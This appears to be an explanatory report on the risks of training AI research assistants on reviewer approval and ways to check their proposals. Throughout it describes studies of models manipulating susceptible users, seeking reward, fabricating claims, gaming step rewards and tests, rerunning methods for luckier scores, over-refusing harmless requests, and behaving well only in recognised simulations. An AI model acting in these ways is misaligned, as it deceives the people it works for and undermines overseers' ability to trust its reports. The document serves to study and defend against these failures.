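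A system may also mislead only the reviewers who are susceptible to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users would reward manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't get much worse. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. A laboratory should therefore compare proposals reviewer by reviewer, because if the system praises the papers of the one reviewer in fifty who responds to it, the average will hardly change.

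### What the system has learned

A convincing but wrong proposal doesn't show what training taught the AI researcher. It may only have learned a habit of making confident forecasts because reviewers rewarded them, without representing reviewers or their approval at all. The counselling model that began most of its replies with "Okay" had probably learned a similar habit.

Ajeya Cotra argued for a more worrying possibility in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a developer using human feedback to train a very capable model on a wide range of tasks. People make mistakes when they rate its work, so an honest answer sometimes gets a lower rating than one that exploits a mistake. A model that understands its training well enough to predict the ratings can therefore get higher ratings than one that is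 always honest. Training would then favour what Cotra calls playing the training game, in which the model does whatever will get a high rating. But the same rewards could also produce a collection of separate habits, each exploiting one mistake, and her argument alone doesn't settle which one training would produce.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that training can produce something close to a model that aims at reward. They trained a large model on many tasks where it could cheat. Its written reasoning came to express a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, and in simulations it took harmful actions for that purpose. When there was no clear grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the task at hand. They didn't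 train on human approval, so the experiment doesn't show how often such training would have this effect. But the results give developers a reason to test a system both when it expects a rating and when it doesn't.

Training on imperfect ratings may also produce neither bad habits nor a goal of winning approval. As in the first selection example, random mistakes can shrink the gain in quality without reversing it. Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment is encouraging because accuracy rose from 49% to 72% even though the general reward model was certainly imperfect. This reasoning doesn't apply to mistakes that the proposal itself can cause. If a certain phrase makes reviewers overlook a flaw, training can teach the AI researcher to use that phrase.

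Asking the AI researcher whether its claims are true may not expose its false ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant trained for users' immediate satisfaction. When it had no information about whether a product had the feature a user wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. Liang and colleagues used the model's answers to multiple-choice questions to estimate what it believed, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. But Wei and colleagues' prosecutor became worse at recognising fabricated claims as training went on, and worse still when they questioned it in the middle of a case. Direct questioning might therefore expose the shopping assistant's false claims but would miss many of the prosecutor's.

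Examining the model's internal activity has not solved the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. This is evidence that proposal A's stated limitation is real, since a detector that works on deliberately induced faults may miss unintended ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that such a failure shows only that the detector doesn't transfer from one case to another. The model may still represent the error in a way another detector could find.

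A developer can test whether an AI researcher aims at approval by changing what earns approval. Suppose reviewers rewarded confidence during training. The developer now includes background documents from which the AI researcher could infer that the next reviewer admires long lists of weaknesses, which no reviewer did during training. An AI researcher with only a habit of confidence should stay confident, while one that aims at approval should start listing weaknesses. A helpful system might also list them, so the developer should use a plan that is already sound and check whether the AI researcher invents weaknesses to please the reviewer. The developer can then repeat the request with no sign that anyone will rate the answer. If the AI researcher invents weaknesses for the reviewer but not when the answer seems unrated, that would be good evidence that it aims at approval, although a very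 capable system might recognise the test.

### Changing the reviewer's stated view

The simplest test for sycophancy is to send the same request several times and change only the reviewer's stated opinion. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory writes 100 requests about lie detection, each in three versions. The reviewer expects internal detectors to succeed in one version, expects them to fail in another, and gives no opinion in the control. Each request asks for a plan and for the probability that a detector trained on instructed lies will also catch uninstructed ones.

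| Reviewer's stated view | Average forecast before training | Average forecast after training |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors will succeed | 48% | 71% |
| No opinion | 46% | 55% |
| Detectors will fail | 44% | 33% |

The gap between the forecasts for the hopeful and sceptical versions has grown from 4 points to 38, although both versions contain the same technical evidence. The same evidence can't justify both forecasts, so the laboratory can tell that at least one is unjustified without knowing the right probability. This makes the test especially useful for alignment research, where correct answers are scarce.

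A small gap may be reasonable, since an expert's opinion provides a little evidence. The request can remove this reason for a gap by stating that the reviewer has drawn a position at random and will argue for it. The laboratory should also have people compare the plans without knowing which version produced them, because an AI researcher could give every reviewer the same number while describing the contrary evidence to only some of them.

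Some of the requests should have known answers. Jittham asked models to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then either asked them to reconsider or told them that the opposite verdict was right. Comparing the two shows whether models change their verdicts to match a stated opinion or would change them whenever they are asked to reconsider. Jittham also counted changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, because a system should change its answer in response to a good objection. In the laboratory's version, the reviewer could raise a valid objection to half of the plans and a mistaken one to the other half.

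This test can't detect deference to an opinion that all reviewers shared throughout training. If every reviewer believed in internal detectors, the AI researcher may defer to that belief whether or not a request mentions it. The rise from 46% to 55% without a stated opinion could reflect such deference or genuine learning. Asking the AI researcher to forecast the result of an experiment that the laboratory has finished but not published would help distinguish the two.

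### Planting known flaws

To measure misleading persuasion, the laboratory needs proposals whose quality it already knows. It can prepare 100 sound outlines, preferably based on experiments that have already worked, and 100 flawed ones. A flawed outline might be a copy of a sound one with a single step changed, such as taking its honesty labels from reviewers who could be fooled. Two versions of the AI researcher, one saved before training and one trained, each write up every outline as a full proposal. Reviewers rate the proposals in their usual time without knowing which outlines are flawed or which version wrote them, and nobody rates two proposals from the same outline.

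The outlines stay the same, so a change in approval must come from how the AI researcher writes them up. The following numbers are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 60 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Flawed proposals accepted | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Overall approval | 45% | 53.5% |
| Share of accepted proposals that are sound | 67% | 58% |

Nearly all of the 8.5-point rise in overall approval comes from flawed proposals, and an accepted proposal is now less likely to be sound. The overall approval figure alone would make this look like progress.

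Half of the proposals in the test are sound by design, probably far more than in normal work. If only one in ten were sound, the same acceptance rates would mean that the sound share of accepted proposals fell from 18% to 13%. This assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as those in the AI researcher's own proposals. The laboratory can check part of that assumption by including both flaws that its reviewers usually notice at once and flaws that took them a day to find, and reporting the results for each group separately.

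The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 flawed proposals per version, if acceptances rose from 30 to 45, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be about 2 to 28 percentage points. That is reasonable evidence that persuasion has increased, but it doesn't show precisely by how much. A rise of 5 points would be indistinguishable from chance.

When told to write up a flawed outline, the AI researcher may instead repair the flaw or warn the reader about it. Both are good results, and the laboratory should record them separately from acceptance. If the trained version gives fewer warnings, the developer should worry even if reviewers catch just as many flaws as before. To find out whether warnings depend on being rated, the laboratory can present half of the outlines as internal notes that nobody will score.

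Checking references takes less work, and the laboratory can do it for every saved version. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that an answer can look sourced when it isn't, and that the difference appears only when someone checks, which preference training usually doesn't include. Someone can look up every reference in a random sample of proposals and count those that don't exist or don't support the claim. If fabrication can increase as fast as it did in the Old Bailey experiment, a check at the end of training would come too late to prevent it.

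The laboratory should keep the planted flaws out of the training reward, since an AI researcher trained to avoid them would pass the test without becoming more honest about other flaws. It can still learn from the results by asking reviewers why they accepted each flawed proposal.

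## Checking approved proposals by carrying them out

Planted flaws test reviewers only on the kinds of mistakes that the laboratory already knows about. To find out whether an ordinary approved proposal works, somebody has to carry it out and measure the result. This check can expose a flaw that every reviewer missed, as long as the measurement doesn't have the same flaw.

In the invented case, the laboratory could check proposal B by applying B's method to proposal A's small model, because human researchers know which of that model's answers are lies, however believable they sound. The plan's own accuracy test would be the wrong check because it relies on the same reviewers. If B's detector caught 90% of the lies that reviewers had spotted but only 20% of those that had fooled them, the laboratory would have found the flaw even if nobody had noticed it in the written proposal.

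### How ratings held up after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether ratings of research ideas predict how the ideas turn out. The ideas came from the group's earlier study, in which expert reviewers rated them as written proposals. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the others. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as factuality, coding and safety, and were meant to take at most three months to carry out.

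The researchers recruited 43 people with research experience, asked which topics they preferred, and randomly assigned each person an idea on one of those topics. AI had generated 24 of the assigned ideas, and humans had written the other 19. Random assignment kept participants from choosing the ideas that looked best, so a later fall in scores can't come from selecting ideas that reviewers had overrated by chance.

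Participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers rated the papers and code without knowing who or what had written the original idea. Each project received four or five reviews.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
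|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, but it is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the differences between the final scores was statistically significant. When they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything in the table except novelty, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost the lead they had as written proposals.

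Participants also spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113 on the human ones. This might explain part of the drop, although reviewers gave both groups similar scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.

Training on approval favours whichever proposals score higher, so the ranking of individual ideas matters more than the averages. Ratings of the written proposals were little help in identifying the better ideas.

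| Correlation between scores on paper and after execution | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The square of the 0.17 correlation is about 0.03, so predicted effectiveness accounted for about 3% of the variation in how effective the AI ideas turned out to be. With only 24 ideas, this estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.54), and disagreement among reviewers makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. Still, the data give no reason to think that choosing the highest-rated ideas would have selected the ones that worked.

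The reviewers' comments suggest why. When reading only the proposals, many judged how good an idea would be if its experiments succeeded, and left out the most important question, whether they would. After the ideas were carried out, the reviewers noticed weak comparisons, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements that they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

Reviewers had also given some AI ideas credit for work that was too expensive to do. One idea included having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised that part in particular. The participant replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Participants dropped the human evaluation from six AI ideas in all, but excluding those ideas barely changed the results.

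Reviewers overrated the agent's ideas even though it hadn't been trained on their ratings. The study therefore doesn't directly test training on approval. Training on those ratings would have reinforced whatever made them too high, including plans for impressive studies that nobody could afford.

The result may not hold for today's much stronger models, or for ideas other than prompting methods. Some recent evidence is consistent with it but does not come from a replication. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared untested rewrites of research ideas with the originals, which their authors had carried out. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite, and access to related literature did not prevent this. However, some of the untested rewrites may really have been better.

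### Carrying out a random sample

Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per idea before computing and review costs. At that rate, the 100,000 rated samples mentioned earlier would cost $266 million and take more than ten million hours, so human researchers can't supply a reward by carrying out every proposal.

A laboratory can carry out a few approved proposals to estimate how often approved proposals work. Suppose reviewers have approved 400 proposals, and the laboratory tests 20 of them chosen at random. If 12 work, the best estimate is that 60% of the approved proposals would work, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. That range is wide, but if the laboratory relied on the reviewers' own confidence instead, it would have no measure of how far off its estimate might be.

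The sample has to be random because testing only the 20 highest-rated proposals would reveal little about the other 380. The laboratory should also carry out some proposals that reviewers rejected. If those work about as often as the approved ones, approval doesn't help identify proposals that work, and there is no reason to expect training on it to improve the research.

### When a benchmark score replaces the reviewer

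Outcome checks become practical at large scale when an AI can do the work and a program can score the result. Chen and colleagues tried this in a study Anthropic published in August 2026, which covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and every method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on a single graphics processor.

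Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 40%. One that closed 90%, 30% and 0% would score zero, even though its ordinary average is also 40%. An agent therefore couldn't make up for failure on one benchmark with a large gain on another.

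Several further checks made it harder for agents to succeed by exploiting the scores. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which the system then froze so that the agent could not invent a different explanation after seeing the result. A monitoring model rejected any method whose code differed materially from the description. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark, which they didn't know about, tested whether an improvement extended beyond the benchmarks they were optimising for.

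For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The researchers also ran behavioural audits, in which one language model invented new situations to provoke the failure and then scored how badly the tested model behaved. The agents' methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

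This is much stronger evidence than a favourable review of the same methods would have been, but it has limits. The same language model was both auditor and judge, so the audits could miss any behaviour it failed to recognise. The check on general ability was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but the methods still passed because the test samples were too small to establish a significant decline.

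### Comparing the agents with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea.

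The comparison favoured the agents because they could see each score and try again, whereas the human researchers had up to eight hours to write a plan and never saw a result. A researcher who learned that an idea had damaged the model's general ability might have fixed it in an afternoon. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would overstate its method's quality by about 8 points. The held-out benchmark shows that the winning methods helped, but it doesn't remove this bias from the comparison with human ideas. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a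 fair contest.

Rating the proposals in advance seems to have mattered little in this setting. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. In two further runs, agents could train only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently surprising. For power seeking, the winning method did much better in the audits than the one found without this filter. For sycophancy, the winning method did worse than the one found without the filter, and barely better than no training. Checking outcomes takes so few resources here that a developer can test a surprising method instead of guessing whether surprise is a good sign.

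### Overoptimising a measured result

Replacing reviewers with measurements doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

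The same happened with harmful requests. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and each improved its score on that benchmark. But each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks the team hadn't optimised for. Some methods had just taught the model to refuse more often. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

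Using several benchmarks makes such shortcuts less rewarding, but perhaps not at the top of the leaderboard. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audits, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. That difference is within the measurement error, so optimising beyond the middle of the leaderboard produced no detectable improvement. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

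Agents also tried to exploit the procedure. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. This is a mild form of cheating, but an unchanged method scored often enough will eventually seem to have improved. A laboratory can prevent this by counting every attempt or by scoring the final choice on fresh data. It also has to keep the fresh data out of later rounds, or the agents will end up optimising for that data too.

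### When an agent's failure says little about the idea

Most research questions don't come with a benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to a language model, and additional computing power. The original authors then reviewed the paper it wrote.

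Both reviewers rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, but they failed at deciding which experiments to run and what the results meant. After testing a few signals from inside a model and finding that none worked, one agent concluded that no such signal would, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

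Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had first considered. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. Automatic reviewers rejected draft after draft and identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model calls unspent.

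Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model working in its own software, produced many of the same failures. A reviewer's rejection is still a human judgment, but these reviewers had spent months on the question and could examine finished experiments.

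The study reveals a problem with having agents carry out proposals and using the results as a reward. A bad result may reflect poor execution of a sound proposal. Suppose an agent's experiments are so small that they have only a 30% chance of detecting a real improvement. About seven in ten sound proposals would then appear to fail, and training would discourage the AI researcher from writing more like them. Over time, the reward would favour ideas that succeed in small, easy tests.

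A developer can reduce this problem by calculating, before each experiment, the smallest improvement the experiment could detect. If the experiment finds nothing but could have missed an improvement worth having, the developer should record the result as inconclusive instead of giving the proposal a low reward. The developer can also have human researchers repeat a random sample of the failed experiments. If many of the proposals then succeed, the agent's results are not yet reliable enough to use as a reward.

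### Forecasting results as a cheaper reward

A third possibility is to train a model to predict which proposals will succeed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. For each pair, they gave a model the research goal and a description of each idea, but not the results, and had it predict which idea had scored higher on the benchmark. The correct answers came from measured scores, so they didn't depend on whether a reviewer found either idea convincing.

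After training, a model with 8 billion parameters answered 77.1% of the test pairs correctly, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. As with the citation judge, a pair counted as correct only if the model answered correctly in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The trained model did worse on pairs with similar results, getting 70.9% of the closest ones right, compared with about 85% of the others.

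The results outside the training data were mixed. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the same model scored 45.7%, close to GPT-5's 46.0%. GPT-5's score also fell, so these pairs were probably harder, but the trained model had lost its advantage. Another version, which learned to reason before answering, scored 67.5% on a separate collection of ideas from several fields, compared with 51.4% for an earlier system based on GPT-4.1.

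Mule and colleagues suggest that such forecasters could serve as reward models for AI agents, but they haven't tested this. It would address one of the two gaps described at the start, because a forecaster trained on measured results doesn't learn reviewers' mistakes. But the forecaster still makes prediction errors, which an AI researcher can learn to exploit, as with any other reward model. The training data also consisted of methods that people had carried out and reported, so a forecaster that can compare two working methods may be much worse at recognising a proposal that could never work.

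The forecaster's explanations also need checking. One version gradually stopped giving useful reasons during training, and sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent" even though neither description contained a date. If the AI researcher trained against such a forecaster, it might learn to make old ideas sound new.

A forecaster is therefore more useful for choosing which proposals to test than for replacing the tests. If a laboratory has 200 proposals and can carry out only 20, it could test the 15 that the forecaster ranks highest and 5 chosen at random from the rest. Results from the top 15 would show whether the forecaster is too optimistic, and results from the random 5 would show whether it is missing good ideas. The laboratory could then add all 20 results to the forecaster's training data. But to do this for alignment proposals, it would first need a measure of success that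 it trusts.

### Whether checkable skills carry over

Even if only some research can be checked by its outcomes, training on that part might improve the rest. An AI researcher that predicts thousands of experimental results could learn what causes models to behave as they do. It might then write better proposals about questions that no experiment can yet settle. Bowkis and colleagues describe a broader hope, that reinforcement learning on a growing range of checkable tasks will lead to good performance on other tasks.

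Models' ability to write well doesn't show that skill carries over to tasks on which human feedback is wrong. People sometimes cite it as evidence because no program can verify good prose. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge prose fairly reliably, so developers could train that skill on human feedback directly.

They also object that a checkable substitute is only as good as the evaluations it relies on, as in the earlier example of an AI researcher that learns to predict the results of flawed honesty tests. More training will improve its predictions but do nothing to make it identify the tests' flaws.

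The original difficulty also applies to checking whether the skill has carried over. If people can't tell sound conceptual proposals from merely convincing ones, they can't tell whether training on experiments has made the conceptual proposals sounder. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or find better ways to evaluate the work itself.

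The main experiments in the studies by Chen and by Kirgis both used Claude Opus 4.8, so they give some indication of what current systems can do. The model could raise benchmark scores on ten alignment failures, but it couldn't produce an acceptable answer to either of two open research questions. Skill at one kind of research evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the other. Neither study trained the model on its research results, so they don't show whether such training would narrow the difference.

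A laboratory could test this more directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data end, so that the testers know the answers but the model has not been trained on them. The laboratory could train one copy of its AI researcher on outcome-checked tasks and leave another unchanged. Both would plan the early stages of the completed projects, and human researchers could compare their decisions with what eventually worked. It would be encouraging if the trained copy did clearly better, though only for questions that somebody had managed to answer.

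### Claims that no outcome check reaches

Some proposals make claims about systems that don't exist yet, so a laboratory can't test those claims directly. It can test whether proposal A's detector catches instructed lies in a small model, and later in a larger one. Success on several existing models makes success on the next one more plausible, but the next model might represent lies differently or learn to avoid detection.

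Other claims are about systems that exist but that nobody can safely test. Suppose a proposal is meant to stop a powerful model from seizing control of a company's computers. The laboratory can't responsibly give the model a real chance to seize them, but it can observe the model in a simulation. However, a model that recognises the simulation might behave well only until it has real access.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even when each test is safe to run. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, a laboratory therefore needs about three million tests without a failure, all resembling the situations the model will meet in use. This is infeasible if each test is a task that takes the model several days. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only during such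 long tasks, and note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark.

Leike's warning about the "easy mode" of current systems applies here too. According to Bowkis and colleagues, developers can now reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, and some of these models' intentions are visible in their written reasoning. Experiments on these models can't show whether a method will work on a system that can hide what it is doing.

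These limits also affect the reward. Suppose a developer scores proposal A partly on its experimental result and partly on reviewers' approval of the argument that the result will apply to a more powerful model. The AI researcher can earn the first part only by producing a detector that works, but it can earn the second by writing a more persuasive argument. If the developer removes the second part, the AI researcher has no reason to exaggerate how well the result will apply, but it also has no reason to examine that question carefully. It may learn to propose experiments that score well whether or not they are relevant to the system the laboratory is worried about.

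## Rewarding the steps of the work instead of the finished proposal

When no experiment can settle a claim, a developer can still look at how the AI researcher arrived at it. Process-based feedback rewards the steps of the work as the AI researcher takes them. The hope is that reviewers can tell whether each step is reasonable even when they can't tell whether the whole plan is sound.

People use the term for three different practices. In step rating, a reviewer or a reward model scores each step of the written reasoning, and training raises those scores. In foresight approval, a reviewer scores each action by how much it seems likely to help with the rest of the task, and later results never change that score. In process inspection, somebody examines the searches, drafts and experiments behind a proposal before deciding how far to trust it, and may not reward them.

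### The case for judging how the work was done

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case for rewarding steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They argued that people already trust many results without having seen similar ones succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, and archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them.

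They thought training AI systems this way could help with tasks where outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect, such as alignment research, AI policy and forecasts over decades. They also thought it would remove the incentive to game an outcome measure, because the reward would not depend on one.

The method requires dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system might clarify the question, search for papers, and check whether each study was a randomised trial with participants similar to that person. People can demonstrate and rate each step. In the invented case, the steps might be to define a lie, find a source of correct labels, choose a model and design a test. A reviewer who had to approve the source of labels separately would be more likely to ask what happens when a lie succeeds,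 and asking this reveals the flaw in proposal B.

The telescope is an easier case than alignment research. Its engineers knew what each part had to do and could test many of the parts on the ground. Alignment researchers understand few of their components that well. A reviewer who judges a step by whether it looks sensible in advance is also still giving approval, just to a smaller piece of work.

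Ought also expected strong pressure against the approach, because training a whole system on one overall score will almost always raise that score more than training its parts separately. But training the whole system also changes the parts until they no longer do the distinct jobs people designed them for, so nobody can judge them one at a time.

### Step ratings in mathematics

Researchers first tested step ratings on mathematics, where a person can usually recognise a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared rewarding right answers with rewarding right steps on grade-school word problems. Both methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but models needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to reason correctly. Faulty reasoning lay behind 3.4% of right answers, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

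Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder, competition-style problems. Reviewers marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model on the marks. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem and kept the one this model scored highest. This gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautions that nobody knows how broadly the results apply outside mathematics.

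Lightman and colleagues used the step scores to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training on such scores gives a model more opportunity to exploit their errors. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on problems from a difficult school competition, using step scores as the only reward. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed about 4%. With another, the score reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model learned to answer every problem with one sentence, in which it said it would solve the problem step by step. The second reward model scored a solution by its worst step, and this sentence had no mathematical mistakes to lower its score because it contained no mathematics.

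The researchers also reworded the solutions written for the first reward model without changing their mathematics. On new problems, this lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so about 43% of the gain had come from the wording. An important limit of this experiment is that the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems before training. As in the reading experiment with truncated passages, there was little for training to improve except appearances.

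Models can also game step rewards by adding or merging steps, as they did in *ScalePRM*'s mathematics experiments. For example, if the reward is the share of steps that are correct, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong step scores 0.75. Adding six trivial but correct steps raises the score to 0.9 without fixing the mistake.

Because marking steps by hand takes so long, some systems estimate the marks automatically. A model continues a solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that these scores still depend on knowing the final answer. Nobody has a known answer for the alignment claims that most need this kind of feedback.

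### Step ratings for open-ended research

Recent systems for open-ended work often have a language model judge the steps. *COGTRL* (2026) trains models to write the method for a scientific study. It scores the steps from 1 to 5 for fit with the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability, feasibility and potential impact. It also scores a written trace of the thinking behind the steps, and one part of the reward combines the two:

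reward = step quality × sigmoid(trace quality − α)

Both qualities are scored from 0 to 1, and α is a constant. If α is 0.5, an excellent trace multiplies the step score by 0.62 and a terrible one multiplies it by 0.38. Good reasoning therefore earns little reward if the steps are poor. These scores are all judgments of text, so a method can score high for testability without having passed a test.

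An experiment with written critiques shows how step rewards can fail outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to explain its judgments and rewarded explanations that resembled people's critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques. The researchers noticed the problem because the reward for its explanations rose while the reward for its final judgments fell.

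Several proposed remedies tie step scores to a more reliable check. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier of the final answer to control how much the step scores count. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) describes a system that scores each step of a web search against written principles, then adjusts those scores according to whether the whole task succeeded. The systems that Liu and colleagues survey include one for writing programs, whose reward for reasoning depends on running the code. These remedies suit tasks with checkable results. A laboratory that turns to process-based feedback because it can't check the result has nothing comparable to tie the scores to.

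A reward described as "outcome-level" may still be a rating of the proposal itself. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses the term for a reward for research proposals. The method divides the finished proposal into separate ideas, scores their originality and relevance, and compares the plan with published literature to judge its feasibility. Nobody carries out the proposal, so the reward doesn't depend on how the research turns out.

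### Ignoring the rewards that come later

Even with a reward for every step, ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards across the whole task. An early step can therefore be reinforced because it makes later steps easier to score well on, even if nobody would approve of it for that purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is myopic because it considers only the reward for the current step, but the reviewer's approval takes into account what the step will lead to.

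The AI researcher first takes one action, such as choosing how to label its data. A reviewer estimates how much this will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. Training then makes the action more or less likely according to that estimate and any reward the action earned immediately. The procedure starts again for the next action, and nothing that happens there changes the reward for the first. The two kinds of training therefore maximise different quantities:

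ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + reviewer's approval of this step

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it earned more reward the more of those tests the program passed. A language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example by giving them all the same expected output, so its programs passed without solving the problem. Under MONA, with the same grading, Gemini earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

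For example, suppose the grader likes both sets of tests equally, and the program earns more reward on average when the tests are trivial.

| Tests written in the first step | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the program | What ordinary training counts | What MONA counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA removes that incentive, but it encourages thorough tests only if the grader can recognise them. The task had only two steps, and the researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but it provides little evidence of how large the benefit would be in a research project.

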